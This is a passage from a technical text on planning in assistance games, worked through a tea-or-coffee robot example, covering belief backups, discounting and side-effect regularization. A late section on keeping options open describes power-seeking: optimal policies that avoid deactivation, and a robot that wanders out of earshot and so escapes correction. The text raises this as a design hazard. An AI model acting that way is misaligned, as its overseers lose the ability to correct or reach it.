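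Let σ be a conditional plan that begins with action a_R, and let σ(a_H, s′) be the plan it continues with after the human does a_H and the world moves to s′. For a known θ, its value is

α_σ(s, θ) = Σ_{a_H} π_H(a_H | s, θ) [ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) α_{σ(a_H, s′)}(s′, θ) ]

For each state s, the list of these values, one for each θ, is the plan's α-vector. The robot's best value is then

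V_t(s, b) = max_σ Σ_θ b(θ) α_σ(s, θ)

The formula for α contains neither the belief nor Bayes' rule. In the backup, the robot multiplies each new belief b′(θ) by the probability Pr(a_H | s, b) of reaching it. That probability is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two factors cancel and leave π_H(a_H | s, θ) b(θ). The robot can therefore evaluate every plan separately for each θ and average over θ only at the end. It doesn't need to update its belief while it follows a plan, because the plan already specifies what to do after each observation.

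Each plan's value is a sum of fixed numbers weighted by b(θ), so it is linear in b. When θ has two possible values, each plan's value is a straight line over p, and V_t is the highest line at each point. With three values, the lines become planes, and Kaelbling and colleagues describe their upper surface as a bowl with flat facets. For any finite horizon, V_t is therefore piecewise linear and convex, where convex means that the value at an average of beliefs is never more than the average of the values at those beliefs. With an infinite horizon and γ below 1, the value is still convex but may have infinitely many pieces. A long enough finite horizon approximates it to any desired accuracy.

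Because the value function is convex in the belief, evidence never reduces the robot's expected value if it carries no penalty and the human model is correct. The current belief is the average of the beliefs that might follow, so the average value after the evidence is at least the value before it. Suppose the drinks robot has one action left and could hear an answer first, without penalty or delay. At p = 0.5, the answer would move its belief to 0.8 or 0.2. Both beliefs have value 6, while 0.5 has value 0, so the answer raises the expected value by 6.

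At p = 0.9 the same answer has no value, because an answer before a single choice has value only if it could change that choice. The belief would move to 0.973 or 0.692, and the robot would bring tea in either case. Both beliefs lie on the same linear piece of the value function, so the expected value with the answer is 8, the same as bringing tea without it.

### Solving the tea-or-coffee problem

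The world state stays the same until the task ends, so each plan's α-vector is a pair of numbers, written (value if θ is tea, value if θ is coffee).

With one step left, bringing tea gives (10, −10) and bringing coffee gives (−10, 10). Asking gives (−1, −1) because the robot has no time to use the answer. One of the two drinks always has an expected value of at least 0, so the best plan is to bring the more likely drink. At p = 0.5, its value is 0.

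One backup adds the plan "ask, then follow the answer". The human's answers are equally reliable for both drinks, so the plan is worth 4.4 whichever drink the human wants, and its α-vector, (4.4, 4.4), is a horizontal line. Bringing tea is worth 20p − 10, which exceeds 4.4 only if p is above 0.72. By symmetry, bringing coffee is better than asking only if p is below 0.28. The robot should ask when p is between 0.28 and 0.72. At p = 0.5, the backup raises the value from 0 to 4.4. This increase is the value of the information minus the penalties for asking and for the delay.

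A second backup allows the robot to ask twice. It could ask, stop if the answer is tea, and otherwise ask once more and follow the second answer. If the human does want tea, this is worth

−1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4.4) = 6.992

and if the human wants coffee, it is worth

−1 + 0.9 × (0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 4.4) = 0.368

Together with the mirror image of this plan, there are now five plans that are best for some belief:

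| Plan with three steps left | Value (tea, coffee) | Best for p |
|---|---|---|
| Bring coffee | (−10, 10) | below 0.225 |
| Ask; stop if the answer is coffee, otherwise ask once more and follow that answer | (0.368, 6.992) | 0.225 to 0.391 |
| Ask, then follow the answer | (4.4, 4.4) | 0.391 to 0.609 |
| Ask; stop if the answer is tea, otherwise ask once more and follow that answer | (6.992, 0.368) | 0.609 to 0.775 |
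| Bring tea | (10, −10) | above 0.775 |

The extra step doesn't help a robot that starts at p = 0.5. The first answer moves its belief to 0.8 or 0.2, both outside the range where asking is best, so its value stays at 4.4. The extra step does help a robot that starts at p = 0.7. If it hears "tea", it is confident enough to act, but "coffee" lowers its belief to 0.368, where asking again is better than acting. As the number of steps left grows from one to five, its value rises from 4 to 4.4, 5.00, 5.06 and 5.14, and with more steps it approaches 5.15.

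With no limit on the number of steps, the solution again has five linear pieces. Three of them correspond to familiar plans: the robot brings tea if p is above 0.775, brings coffee if p is below 0.225, and asks once and follows the answer if p is between 0.463 and 0.537. If p is between 0.537 and 0.775, the robot asks and brings tea if it hears "tea". If it hears "coffee", it asks again, and a second "coffee" makes it bring coffee. If the second answer is "tea", the two answers cancel out, p returns to its original value, and the robot restarts the plan. This plan is worth 6.544 if the human wants tea and 1.912 if the human wants coffee. The plan for p between 0.225 and 0.463 is the same with tea and coffee swapped.

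All these thresholds depend on γ, the rewards and the reliability of the answers, and γ also changes how many questions are worth asking. The tiger problem shows how much the rewards and reliability matter. Kaelbling and colleagues give their agent 10 for opening the right door and −100 for opening the wrong one. Starting from an even belief, the optimal agent listens until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. After one sound, it believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on that side, so opening the other door would have an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. When Kaelbling and colleagues lowered the accuracy of the agent's hearing from 85% to 65%, the required lead rose from two to five. The agent can follow either policy with a counter, without tracking a belief.

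### How plans multiply, and how pruning removes them

To build a plan for t steps, one chooses a first action and then a plan for the remaining t − 1 steps after each possible observation. If there are N shorter plans, |A| actions and |Ω| possible observations, this gives |A| × N^|Ω| new plans. In an assistance game, an observation is a combination of the human's action and the next world state, so the exponent can be large. The drinks problem is about as mild as it gets. Only asking leads to further choices, and there are only two answers, so N plans become N² + 2. Even so, the numbers soon get out of hand:

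| Steps left | All plans | Plans built from earlier survivors | Plans that survive pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 123 | 11 | 5 |
| 4 | 15,131 | 27 | 7 |
| 5 | 228,947,163 | 51 | 7 |

Pruning removes every plan that is not the best one for any belief. The robot can reject "ask, then bring tea whatever the answer" by comparing it with one other plan, because its vector (8, −10) is never better than that of bringing tea straight away. Other plans must be compared with several alternatives. Asking with one step left gives (−1, −1), which is better than bringing tea only if p is below 0.45 and better than bringing coffee only if p is above 0.55. No belief satisfies both conditions, so the robot can discard this plan too, even though neither drink is better than asking at every belief.

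To detect such cases, one can solve a linear program for each plan that finds the belief at which it beats all other plans by the largest margin. If that margin is not positive, one can discard the plan. This is safe for later backups too, because at any belief the robot might have when it reaches that plan, some surviving plan is at least as good.

The simplest algorithm builds all the candidates at each step before pruning them, which takes a lot of computation when there are many observations. Kaelbling and colleagues propose the witness algorithm, which starts with one plan and searches for a belief, called a witness, at which the plans collected so far give too low a value. It adds the best plan for that belief and repeats until it can find no more witnesses. Another exact method, incremental pruning, discards useless pieces while building the candidates. Exact solution remains intractable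 in the worst case, whichever pruning method is used.

### Planning on a frozen belief

Planning as though the belief will never change means skipping step 4 and looking up the next value at (s′, b) instead of (s′, b′). This takes much less computation, because each backup involves only the world states and a single belief. But in the drinks problem, it also restricts the robot to plans that do the same thing after every answer, so no number of backups will produce the plan "ask, then follow the answer".

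Freezing the belief also distorts the robot's predictions about the human. The planner predicts each human action from the same belief, as though the human's taste were drawn afresh at every step. At p = 0.5, it predicts that two successive answers will disagree with probability 0.5. Because the same person gives both answers, the correct probability is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* for an agent that is unsure about transitions. The agent can sample a new transition model from a fixed posterior at every step, or sample one at the start of an episode and keep it. They optimise the first objective, which is more general, and reserve the term "Bayes-optimal" for the best policy under the second. The fixed human parameter θ corresponds to the second case.

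Some planners keep the frozen belief and give the agent extra reward for learning. Chen and colleagues, who consider the exact belief backup intractable, add a bonus proportional to the expected change in the agent's belief, measured as the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities.

For the drinks robot, the expected change from asking is 2.4p(1 − p), which is 0.6 at p = 0.5 and 0.384 at p = 0.8. If the weight w on the bonus is between about 1.67 and 4.17, a robot that starts at p = 0.5 asks once and then brings the drink the human named, as in the full solution. It never asks if w = 1, and if w = 5 it asks again at p = 0.8, although the human would be better off with the drink. The belief backup needs no such weight, because a question's value in that backup is only the expected improvement in the human's reward.

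## What the discount factor does in the averaged backup

The discount factor γ sets how much the reward from a later, better-informed choice counts relative to the reward available now. It also affects how quickly value iteration converges. We assume for now that the robot knows γ and that γ is the same for every θ. If γ varied with θ, the human parameter would affect how much later rewards are discounted as well as how large rewards are.

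### How quickly the values settle

Let V and W be two guesses at the value of every state and belief, and let D be the largest gap between them. When one backup is applied to each, the immediate reward for a given state, belief and robot action is the same in both calculations and cancels. Both calculations also use the same human model and transition model, so they weight the next states and beliefs by the same probabilities. The two totals for that action therefore differ by at most γ times the average gap at the next states and beliefs, which is at most γD. Taking the maximum over actions doesn't widen the gap, because the largest items in two lists can't differ by more than the largest difference between matching items.

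So one backup shrinks the largest gap to at most γD. The backup leaves the optimal values V* unchanged, so setting W = V* shows that each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, whatever the starting values. *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani, 2025) gives this proof for a belief over two hidden states. The proof holds even though there are infinitely many beliefs, because it treats each one separately.

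If no reward is larger than 10 in size, V* is at most 10/(1 − γ) in size, and values that start at zero are wrong by at most that much. After k sweeps the error is at most

γᵏ × 10/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9 the initial error is at most 100, and 66 sweeps guarantee an error below 0.1. At γ = 0.99 it is at most 1,000, and the same guarantee takes 917 sweeps. Most of the extra sweeps are needed because the error shrinks more slowly per sweep, and the rest because the initial error can be larger. Hirling and colleagues call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, which is 10 steps in the first case and 100 in the second.

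These counts are for the worst case. The drinks robot can never earn more than 10, because the first drink ends the task, so at γ = 0.9 the bound guarantees an error below 0.1 after 44 sweeps. In practice, value iteration needs far fewer. At p = 0.7, the value was 5.14 after five sweeps, against a limit of about 5.15. Later sweeps add little because they change only what happens in long runs of contradictory answers, which are rare.

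The argument requires the same human model in every sweep. If a planner revises the model between sweeps, the two calculations use different probabilities, and the bound on the gap fails.

### What γ makes a question worth

Asking a question reduces the drinks robot's reward now, and any benefit comes at least one step later. At p = 0.5, bringing either drink immediately has a value of 0. Asking once and following the answer has a value of −1 + 6γ, which is positive only if γ is above 1/6. With a smaller γ, the robot brings a drink at random.

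Suppose the robot asks and hears "tea", so that p = 0.8. Bringing tea is now worth 6. If the robot asks again, it hears "tea" with probability 0.68, and its belief rises to 0.941, where tea is worth 8.82. With probability 0.32 it hears "coffee", and its belief returns to 0.5, where bringing either drink is worth 0. If the robot had to bring a drink after the second answer, the expected value would be 0.68 × 8.82 + 0.32 × 0 = 6, the same as bringing tea without asking again. The second question can be worth asking only because the robot may ask a third when the first two answers disagree.

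At the break-even γ, asking and bringing tea are both worth 6 at p = 0.8. The value at p = 0.5 is then −1 + 6γ, so the break-even condition is

−1 + γ[6 + 0.32(6γ − 1)] = 6

This simplifies to 1.92γ² + 5.68γ − 7 = 0, and the positive solution is about 0.936. For a robot that starts at p = 0.5, the results are as follows:

| Discount factor | What the robot does | Average number of questions | Chance of the right drink |
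|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | Brings either drink at once | 0 | 50% |
| Between 1/6 and 0.936 | Asks once and follows the answer | 1 | 80% |
| Above 0.936 | Asks until one drink is two answers ahead | 2.9 | 94% |

The table has only three rows because once one drink is two answers ahead, bringing it is worth 8.82, while asking another question is worth 8.03 even with γ = 1.

Raising γ makes the second question more worthwhile by reducing the loss from delay and increasing the value of the information. At γ = 0.9, the chance to ask again after a disagreement adds 1.41 to the average value of what follows, but the penalty of 1 and a loss of 0.74 from delay leave a net loss of 0.33. At γ = 0.99, the loss from delay falls to 0.08. The value of the information rises to 1.81 because any further questions the robot might need also lose less to delay. The net gain is 0.74.

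The more confident the robot is, the higher the discount factor γ must be for asking to be worthwhile. At p = 0.7, the break-even γ is about 0.78. Above p = 0.865, no discount factor is high enough, because the answer is worth less than the penalty for asking.

This ceiling exists because the robot uses what it learns only once. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, consider an agent that can use the information at every later step. Exploring costs it Δ in expected immediate reward and adds an expected D to each step afterwards. The total gain is γD/(1 − γ), so exploring pays if

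γ > Δ/(Δ + D)

For example, suppose a robot serves the same human every morning and sees the reward. Tea is always worth 0.5. Coffee is worth 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0, and serving it once would reveal which. Trying coffee gives 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 less reward than tea on average that morning, but the expected gain on each later morning is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the robot should try it if γ is above 0.75. However small the chance that the human loves coffee, the robot should try it if γ is close enough to 1, because a discovery would increase the reward every morning from then on.

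A high γ doesn't always favour the less familiar option. Hirling and colleagues study an agent that repeatedly tosses one of two biased coins without knowing which one wins more often. If one coin reveals more than the other, a larger γ makes the agent choose the more informative coin over a wider range of beliefs. But if both are equally informative, the best choice at any γ is the coin that currently looks better. The same was true of the drinks robot that served one human forever and saw its rewards.

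### Delay is not always a cost

Discounting shrinks later losses as well as later rewards. Tannira and Bettencourt note that an agent will postpone a loss forever if the loss always grows more slowly than discounting shrinks it. A robot that can ask questions may do something similar. Suppose a patient needs one of two unpleasant treatments. The right one has a reward of −10, the wrong one −30, and each question −1. With γ = 0.9, asking forever is worth −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, the same as giving the right treatment immediately. The robot is never certain which treatment is right, so its best plan is to keep asking and never treat the patient. With γ = 0.99, asking forever is worth −100, and the problem disappears.

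One could also replace the discount factor with a fixed penalty for each unit of time, as *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva, 2026) does. Its agent moves towards one of two targets. The agent knows the reward at one target and learns the reward at the other from noisy observations that arrive at set times. It is often best to stay uncommitted, especially if the two rewards are hard to tell apart and the time penalty is small.

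Wang and colleagues also show when further observations stop being worth the wait. If each observation has noise with standard deviation σ, after j observations the next one can improve the expected final reward by at most σ/√(2πj(j + 1)). With σ = 10, a penalty of 1 between observations and no penalty for reaching a target, the agent can ignore all observations after the fourth. Doubling σ would raise this cutoff. A fixed penalty matters less when the rewards at stake are larger, whereas the loss from discounting grows in proportion to the reward the agent is waiting for.

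### Discounting in agents that also value information

When an agent receives a bonus for learning in addition to the task reward, γ can also affect how much it explores. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, study problems like tea-or-coffee, in which an agent makes observations and then commits to a final action. They add the expected information gain, in nats, to the reward for each observation. They argue that because the agent gets this bonus immediately and the task reward later, lowering γ gives information relatively more weight and makes the agent explore slightly more early on. In their experiments, performance changed little between γ = 0.9 and γ = 1.

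In the drinks problem, the bonus for a first question at p = 0.5 would be 0.19, which lowers the break-even γ from 0.167 to 0.135. Reducing γ still makes asking less attractive, because the reward for bringing a drink now isn't discounted. Cooper and Velasquez describe a shift between the bonus and later rewards, but this shift doesn't make a robot with a lower γ ask more questions here.

A high γ also does not correct for a badly chosen bonus. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that may ring one day. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, or play with a display that produces random digits and colours. An agent rewarded for surprising observations chooses the display at every γ below 1, although it learns nothing from it. An agent rewarded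 for information gain chooses to inspect at every γ below 1. Without discounting, this second agent is indifferent, because watching for the alarm eventually gives it the same total information. In this example, discounting encourages learning because it gives the agent a reason to learn sooner.

In *Learning to Explore* (2026), language-model agents took more steps on average in every environment as γ rose from 0.5 to 1. With γ near 1, they collected redundant or noisy information that interfered with their decisions, so the developers settled on 0.9. More information can't hurt an exact planner with a correct model, so the problem at high γ probably came from how the trained models used long histories.

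Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a language model to play repeated episodes in the same environment, with no bonus for exploring and a separate discount factor between episodes. Setting that factor to 0 removes any incentive to gather information for later episodes. In a gridworld, this lowered the average score from 0.670 to 0.408, on a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an agent with full knowledge scores 1. In simple three-option gambling tasks, it made no appreciable difference. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the model still explored in these tasks because its choices were close to random at first and became more decisive as evidence accumulated. An exact backup does not explore by chance in this way, so the drinks robot never asks when γ = 0.

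### When the human reveals θ unprompted

So far the robot has had to ask. But people often say what they want in their own time, and then the robot has to decide what to do while it waits. Suppose the drinks robot can't ask, but at each step the human has a probability q of naming the right drink. Waiting carries no penalty, so its only cost is the delay. If the robot hasn't heard yet, waiting is worth

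10γq / (1 − γ(1 − q))

At p = 0.7, bringing tea now is worth 4. With γ = 0.9, waiting is better if q is above 0.074, or an average wait of less than about 13.5 steps. With γ = 0.99, the robot should wait for a human who takes almost 150 steps on average.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) solves the general version, which it calls a delayed specification assistance game. The human reveals the entire reward function at a random time that doesn't depend on the robot's actions. Until then, the robot learns nothing about θ, and the human's actions don't affect the state of the world. Once the robot knows θ, it follows an optimal policy for that θ and earns V*_θ(s) from its current state s, so the remaining problem is how it should act beforehand.

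If the human speaks with the same probability q at each step, the answer follows from one backup. Let W(s) be the value of arriving in state s before finding out whether the human will speak there. With probability q the human does, and the robot earns V*_θ(s), which is worth E[V*_θ(s)] on average over the belief. With probability 1 − q the robot has to choose an action using only the mean reward R̄, and then faces the same situation in the next state:

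W(s) = q E[V*_θ(s)] + (1 − q) max_a [ R̄(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) W(s′) ]

Moving everything inside the maximum gives

W(s) = max_a [ (1 − q) R̄(s, a) + q E[V*_θ(s)] + (1 − q)γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) W(s′) ]

This is the ordinary backup for an MDP whose known reward function is (1 − q)R̄ + qE[V*_θ] and whose discount factor is (1 − q)γ. The discount includes the factor 1 − q because the robot follows its waiting policy at the next step only if the human still hasn't spoken. Turner and colleagues prove the theorem for rewards that depend only on the state, but the derivation is the same when rewards also depend on the action.

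The backup doesn't need to track the robot's belief, because the robot either still has its original belief or is certain about θ. This makes planning much easier than in a general POMDP, though the robot still has to calculate E[V*_θ(s)] for each state by solving one MDP for every θ or for a sample of them.

With a constant q, the robot also can't use the time it has already waited to predict how much longer it will wait, so its policy doesn't need to change over time. Turner and colleagues recommend assuming a constant q when the designer knows only the average waiting time, in which case q is 1 divided by that average.

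### Why the waiting robot keeps its options open

E[V*_θ(s)] is the average oracle value, the upper bound given earlier on what a robot could earn. It is high in states from which the robot could do well whatever θ is, and low in states where the robot has already ruled out something the human might want.

For example, suppose the robot is waiting beside a counter with tea and coffee things on it, and p = 0.5. It can clear away the coffee things, which earns 0.5 for tidiness under either θ but makes it impossible to serve coffee, lowering E[V*_θ] from 10 to 5. A robot planning on the mean reward alone would clear the counter at once. The waiting robot with γ = 0.9 does so only if q is below 1/81, so that it expects to wait more than 81 steps. With γ = 0.5 the threshold rises to 1/9, because the robot gives less weight to being able to serve coffee later.

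As q approaches 0, the reward approaches R̄ and the discount factor approaches γ, so the robot plans with the mean reward as if it would never learn more about θ. As q approaches 1, the discount factor approaches 0. The robot then plans as if it will learn θ by the next step, so if rewards depend only on the state, it moves to the next state with the highest average oracle value.

Turner and colleagues show that when γ reaches 1 and the robot maximises its average reward per step, only its ability to do well after the revelation matters, because the wait is finite and the time afterwards is infinite. When γ = 0 and rewards depend only on the state, every waiting policy is equally good.

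An earlier method used the same kind of reward to discourage robots from causing side effects, meaning unwanted changes to their surroundings. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna and colleagues reward the robot for being able to complete tasks that might come up later, and they interpret γ as the probability that the current task continues. In the version of their formula in *Be Considerate* (2021), the extra reward in a state where the task hasn't ended is β(1 − γ) times the average optimal value over future tasks. The designer has to choose β, the importance of those tasks. In the delayed specification game, the weight on future ability follows from q, and γ can still be used to describe how much the human cares about delay.

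### The gridworld experiment

Turner and colleagues tested their criterion in two small gridworlds. In Options, an agent heading for a goal can push a crate into a corner, where it stays forever. In Damage, the agent can bump into a person pacing back and forth. The researchers compared an agent that followed the best policy for reaching the goal with one that used attainable utility preservation (AUP). AUP, an existing method, penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue other goals, which here were 20 randomly generated reward functions.

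Neither agent knew the true reward function. Each acted for ten steps and then received credit for the best possible performance under the true reward function from the state it had reached, with γ = 0.996. Turner and colleagues repeated this for 1,000 reward functions that assigned each state a random reward between 0 and 1. They also used an "intended" reward function, which gives 1 for being at the goal and −2 for causing the side effect, and its exact opposite.

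| AUP agent's score minus the plain agent's | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Random rewards: share of cases above zero | 78% | 49% |
| Random rewards: mean | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Random rewards: median | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Intended reward | 472 | 495 |
| Opposite of the intended reward | −2 | −20 |

The large gains on the intended reward come partly from the discount factor. At γ = 0.996, a penalty of 2 at every step forever adds up to 500, so a lasting side effect outweighs almost anything the agent does in its first ten steps. Turner and colleagues find these gains unsurprising, since AUP was designed for such cases. The small losses on the opposite reward are more informative, because they show that the AUP agent could still do nearly as well as the plain one if its designers actually wanted the opposite.

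The results for random rewards are weaker. AUP clearly helped in Options but typically made almost no difference in Damage, and Turner and colleagues don't know why. Bumping into someone may rule out fewer future states than wedging a crate in a corner. The experiment also doesn't test the theorem's solution, because neither agent solved the MDP with reward (1 − q)R̄ + qE[V*_θ]. It shows that the delayed score tends to favour an agent people would already call cautious.

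### Keeping options open and accepting correction

Turner and colleagues warn that it may be a bad idea for a robot to maximise its own ability to pursue many goals. If it shares an environment with people, it might stop them from correcting it or wander too far away for them to reach easily. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner proves that under fairly broad conditions, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids deactivation.

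Within the game itself, the robot has no reason to silence the human, because hearing the true θ can only help it. The danger comes from treating q as a constant. The reward (1 − q)R̄ + qE[V*_θ] then includes value for being able to serve every possible θ, whether or not the human can still say which one is right. Suppose a distant storeroom has supplies for every drink, but the human can't be heard from there. The true q in the storeroom is 0, so a robot that waits there will never get an order. A robot that plans with the same q everywhere may still go there, because it counts the value of options that it will never learn how to use. To avoid this, the designer has to let q depend on the state and the robot's actions, so that the robot's plan includes the loss from moving out of earshot.

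## When the transitions or the discount factor are uncertain too

So far θ has determined what the human wants and how the human behaves. It can also affect how long the task lasts, what the robot's actions lead to, or how much the human minds waiting. For example, some people leave sooner than others if the robot is slow. The robot can then no longer average the reward and solve a single MDP, because the expected discounted visits that weight the rewards depend on θ. The belief backup still works with a small change.

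### Why averaging the transitions fails

For a fixed policy, V_θ = (I − γP_θ)⁻¹ r_θ, where the transition matrix P_θ now depends on θ. The inverse expands to I + γP_θ + γ²P_θ² + ⋯, and the average of P_θ² is not the square of the average P_θ. So a planner that averages the transition matrices before computing the value gets the wrong value, even if the reward is the same for every θ.

For example, suppose a robot brings a human a drink every morning and earns 1 each time. A loyal human always comes back the next morning. A casual human comes back with probability 0.5, and the task ends when the human doesn't return. The robot thinks the two types are equally likely, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9. Serving a loyal human is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 and serving a casual one is worth 1/(1 − 0.45) = 1.818, so the true average value is 5.909. A planner that averages the transitions uses a continuation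 probability of 0.75 and gets 1/(1 − 0.675) = 3.077.

Using the averaged model amounts to redrawing the human's type, loyal or casual, every morning, just as Lin and colleagues draw a new transition model at every step. The human's type doesn't actually change, so there is a 50% chance that the human is loyal and will still be coming after ten mornings. Under the averaged model, the chance that the human will still be coming is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%.

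The error can change what the robot does. If it could end the task now for a single reward of 4, it would stop if it planned with the averaged model, although carrying on is worth almost 6. With a reward of −1 each morning, the averaged model instead overestimates the value, giving −3.077 rather than −5.909, so a long unpleasant task looks better than it is.

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, describes a way to correct the error instead of avoiding it. The method, by Mannor and colleagues, starts from the mean transition model and adds a term for the variance of the transition probabilities. In the example, this kind of second-order correction raises the value from 3.077 to 4.55, closing only about half of the gap. It works better when the robot is less uncertain.

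Averaging the transitions is sometimes harmless. In *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) show that a policy's average value equals its value in the mean model if the transition probabilities out of different states are independent under the belief and the agent never visits a state twice in an episode. They call the second assumption non-restrictive because adding a step counter to the state prevents repeats. But the chance that the human returns is the same unknown number on Tuesday as on Wednesday, so the counter creates separate states whose transition probabilities are not independent. Any human parameter that affects the transitions out of many states violates the first assumption in the same way.

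In the drinks robot example, averaging the transitions is safe if the robot asks only one question. Suppose that after a question the human stays for the answer and the drink with probability either 1 or 0.5, equally likely, and that the robot gets nothing if the human leaves. At p = 0.5, asking once and following the answer is worth −1 + 0.9 × 0.75 × 6 = 3.05, whether one averages the transitions or the values, because the uncertain transition happens only once and its probability is never multiplied by itself. If the robot may ask several questions, the two calculations can differ.

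Without the shortcut of averaging the rewards, planning is harder even for an agent that ignores all evidence. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers a weighted sum of returns over several MDPs. If the MDPs share their transitions, the problem reduces to one MDP with the weighted average reward, but if the transitions differ, finding the best policy may not be feasible. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) looks for the single policy with the highest mean return when the policy may use only the current state and step. It notes that a value function for one model no longer gives the value of being in a state, since the model is unknown. The right weights on the models also depend on how the agent reached the state, because some models are more likely than others to lead there.

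### Letting the next state count as evidence

The belief provides the missing weights. Since the next state now depends on θ, Bayes' rule gets another factor:

b′(θ) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R; θ) · b(θ)

In the backup, the robot computes the probability of each pair of human action and next state by averaging π_H · T over b, and looks up the next value at the updated belief b′.

In the example, the robot expects the human to come back with probability 0.75. If the human does, the belief that the human is loyal rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.75 = 2/3. The next value is therefore 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 1.818 = 7.273, and the backup gives

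1 + 0.9 × 0.75 × 7.273 = 5.909

which is the true average. The one-step prediction of 0.75 is the same as in the averaged model. The only difference is that the belief moves after the human returns.

Conditional plans and α-vectors work as before. One calculates each plan's value separately for each θ, using that θ's transitions, then averages these values over the belief. The value function is still piecewise linear and convex for any finite horizon.

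### When the discount factor is the unknown

An unknown discount factor leads to the same algebra. Suppose γ_θ is either 0.9 or 0.45, with equal probability. These are the products of discount and continuation probability from the last example, so a reward of 1 at every step is again worth 5.909 on average. A reward t steps away has an average weight of (0.9ᵗ + 0.45ᵗ)/2, which is not a power of any single number:

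| Steps from now | Average weight on a reward | Share of that weight from γ = 0.9 | Discount for waiting one more step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.675 |
| 1 | 0.675 | 0.667 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.8 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.410 | 0.889 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.175 | 0.999 | 0.8996 |

The discount for one more step starts at the average, 0.675, and rises towards 0.9. Far in the future, rewards discounted at 0.45 are almost zero, so nearly all the remaining weight comes from the 0.9 discount factor.

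Economists know this effect from long-term investments. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argues that someone who must decide now without knowing which interest rate will apply in the distant future should average the discount factors, not the rates. He proves that the effective rate then falls towards the lowest possible one as the horizon grows. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7% a year, averaging the rates gives 4%, which makes a dollar in 200 years worth about 0.03 cents today. Averaging the discount factors makes it worth 6.8 cents, as if the rate were about 1.35%. His formula weights each rate by its probability times its discount factor, divided by the total, which has the same form as Bayes' rule.

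The resemblance is exact if discounting stands for a risk that the task will end. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) treat γ as the probability that an episode continues for another step, which is unknown but fixed during the episode. They build on a 1998 result by Sozou. If the belief about the risk per unit of time is an exponential distribution with mean k, the average weight on a reward at time t is 1/(1 + kt). This is hyperbolic discounting, which describes people's and animals' choices better than a constant γ does. To find the value of a fixed policy, one can compute its value for each γ and take the weighted sum, just as one averages an α-vector.

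Uncertainty about γ can also make the values infinite. If γ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average of γᵗ is 1/(t + 1), and the sum of these averages over t grows without limit. A reward of 1 at every step then has infinite average value, although its value is finite for each possible γ. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) gives a condition that separates finite from infinite values when the belief about the risk is a gamma distribution. Ruling out values of γ above some limit below 1 avoids the problem, and the earlier convergence argument then works with that limit in place of γ.

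### How a planner can reverse its own plans

Suppose the robot can earn either 8 at step 3 or 10 at step 4. At the start, the 8 is worth 8 × 0.410 = 3.28 and the 10 is worth 10 × 0.349 = 3.49, so the robot plans to wait. Whether it still waits when step 3 arrives depends on what γ_θ stands for.

If γ_θ includes the chance that a casual human leaves, reaching step 3 is evidence that the human is loyal, and the robot's belief that they are has risen to 0.889. The discount for one more step is 0.85 and waiting is worth 8.5, so the robot keeps to its plan. Schultheis and colleagues derive the same kind of update for a gamma belief, in which the expected risk falls the longer the task survives.

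If γ_θ describes the human's impatience, the passing of time is not evidence about it, so at step 3 the robot still gives each value a probability of 0.5. If it recalculates from there, the discount for one more step is 0.675 and waiting is worth 6.75, so it abandons its plan and takes the 8, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

Neither possible human would change their mind. Someone with γ = 0.9 prefers the 10 at both times, and someone with γ = 0.45 prefers the 8 at both times. The reversal happens because the restarted average gives the impatient human's rewards more weight at step 3 than the original plan did.

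Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove in *Time Consistent Discounting* that an agent avoids such reversals in every environment exactly when its later weights on future rewards are proportional to its original ones. An agent that measures delay from the current step meets this condition only if γ is constant. The robot can instead measure delay from the original start by multiplying the weight on each θ by γ_θ at every step, as well as by the likelihood of any new evidence. After three steps, the patient human has a weight of 0.889 in the plan, although the probability that the human is patient is still 0.5.

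Restarting can be very harmful. In an example from the same paper, an agent can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after, and so on. If the agent cares only about the current step and the next, it always plans to collect the reward at the next step, so it keeps postponing and never collects anything. With a constant γ of 0.9, it would collect 3/4 at the third step. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that small inconsistencies, such as rounding errors, cause only small losses.

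A planner that uses a discount factor of 0.675 at every step doesn't reverse its plans, but the plans are wrong. It would take the 8 from the start, and it values a permanent reward of 1 at 3.077.

### The human's discount factor and the robot's

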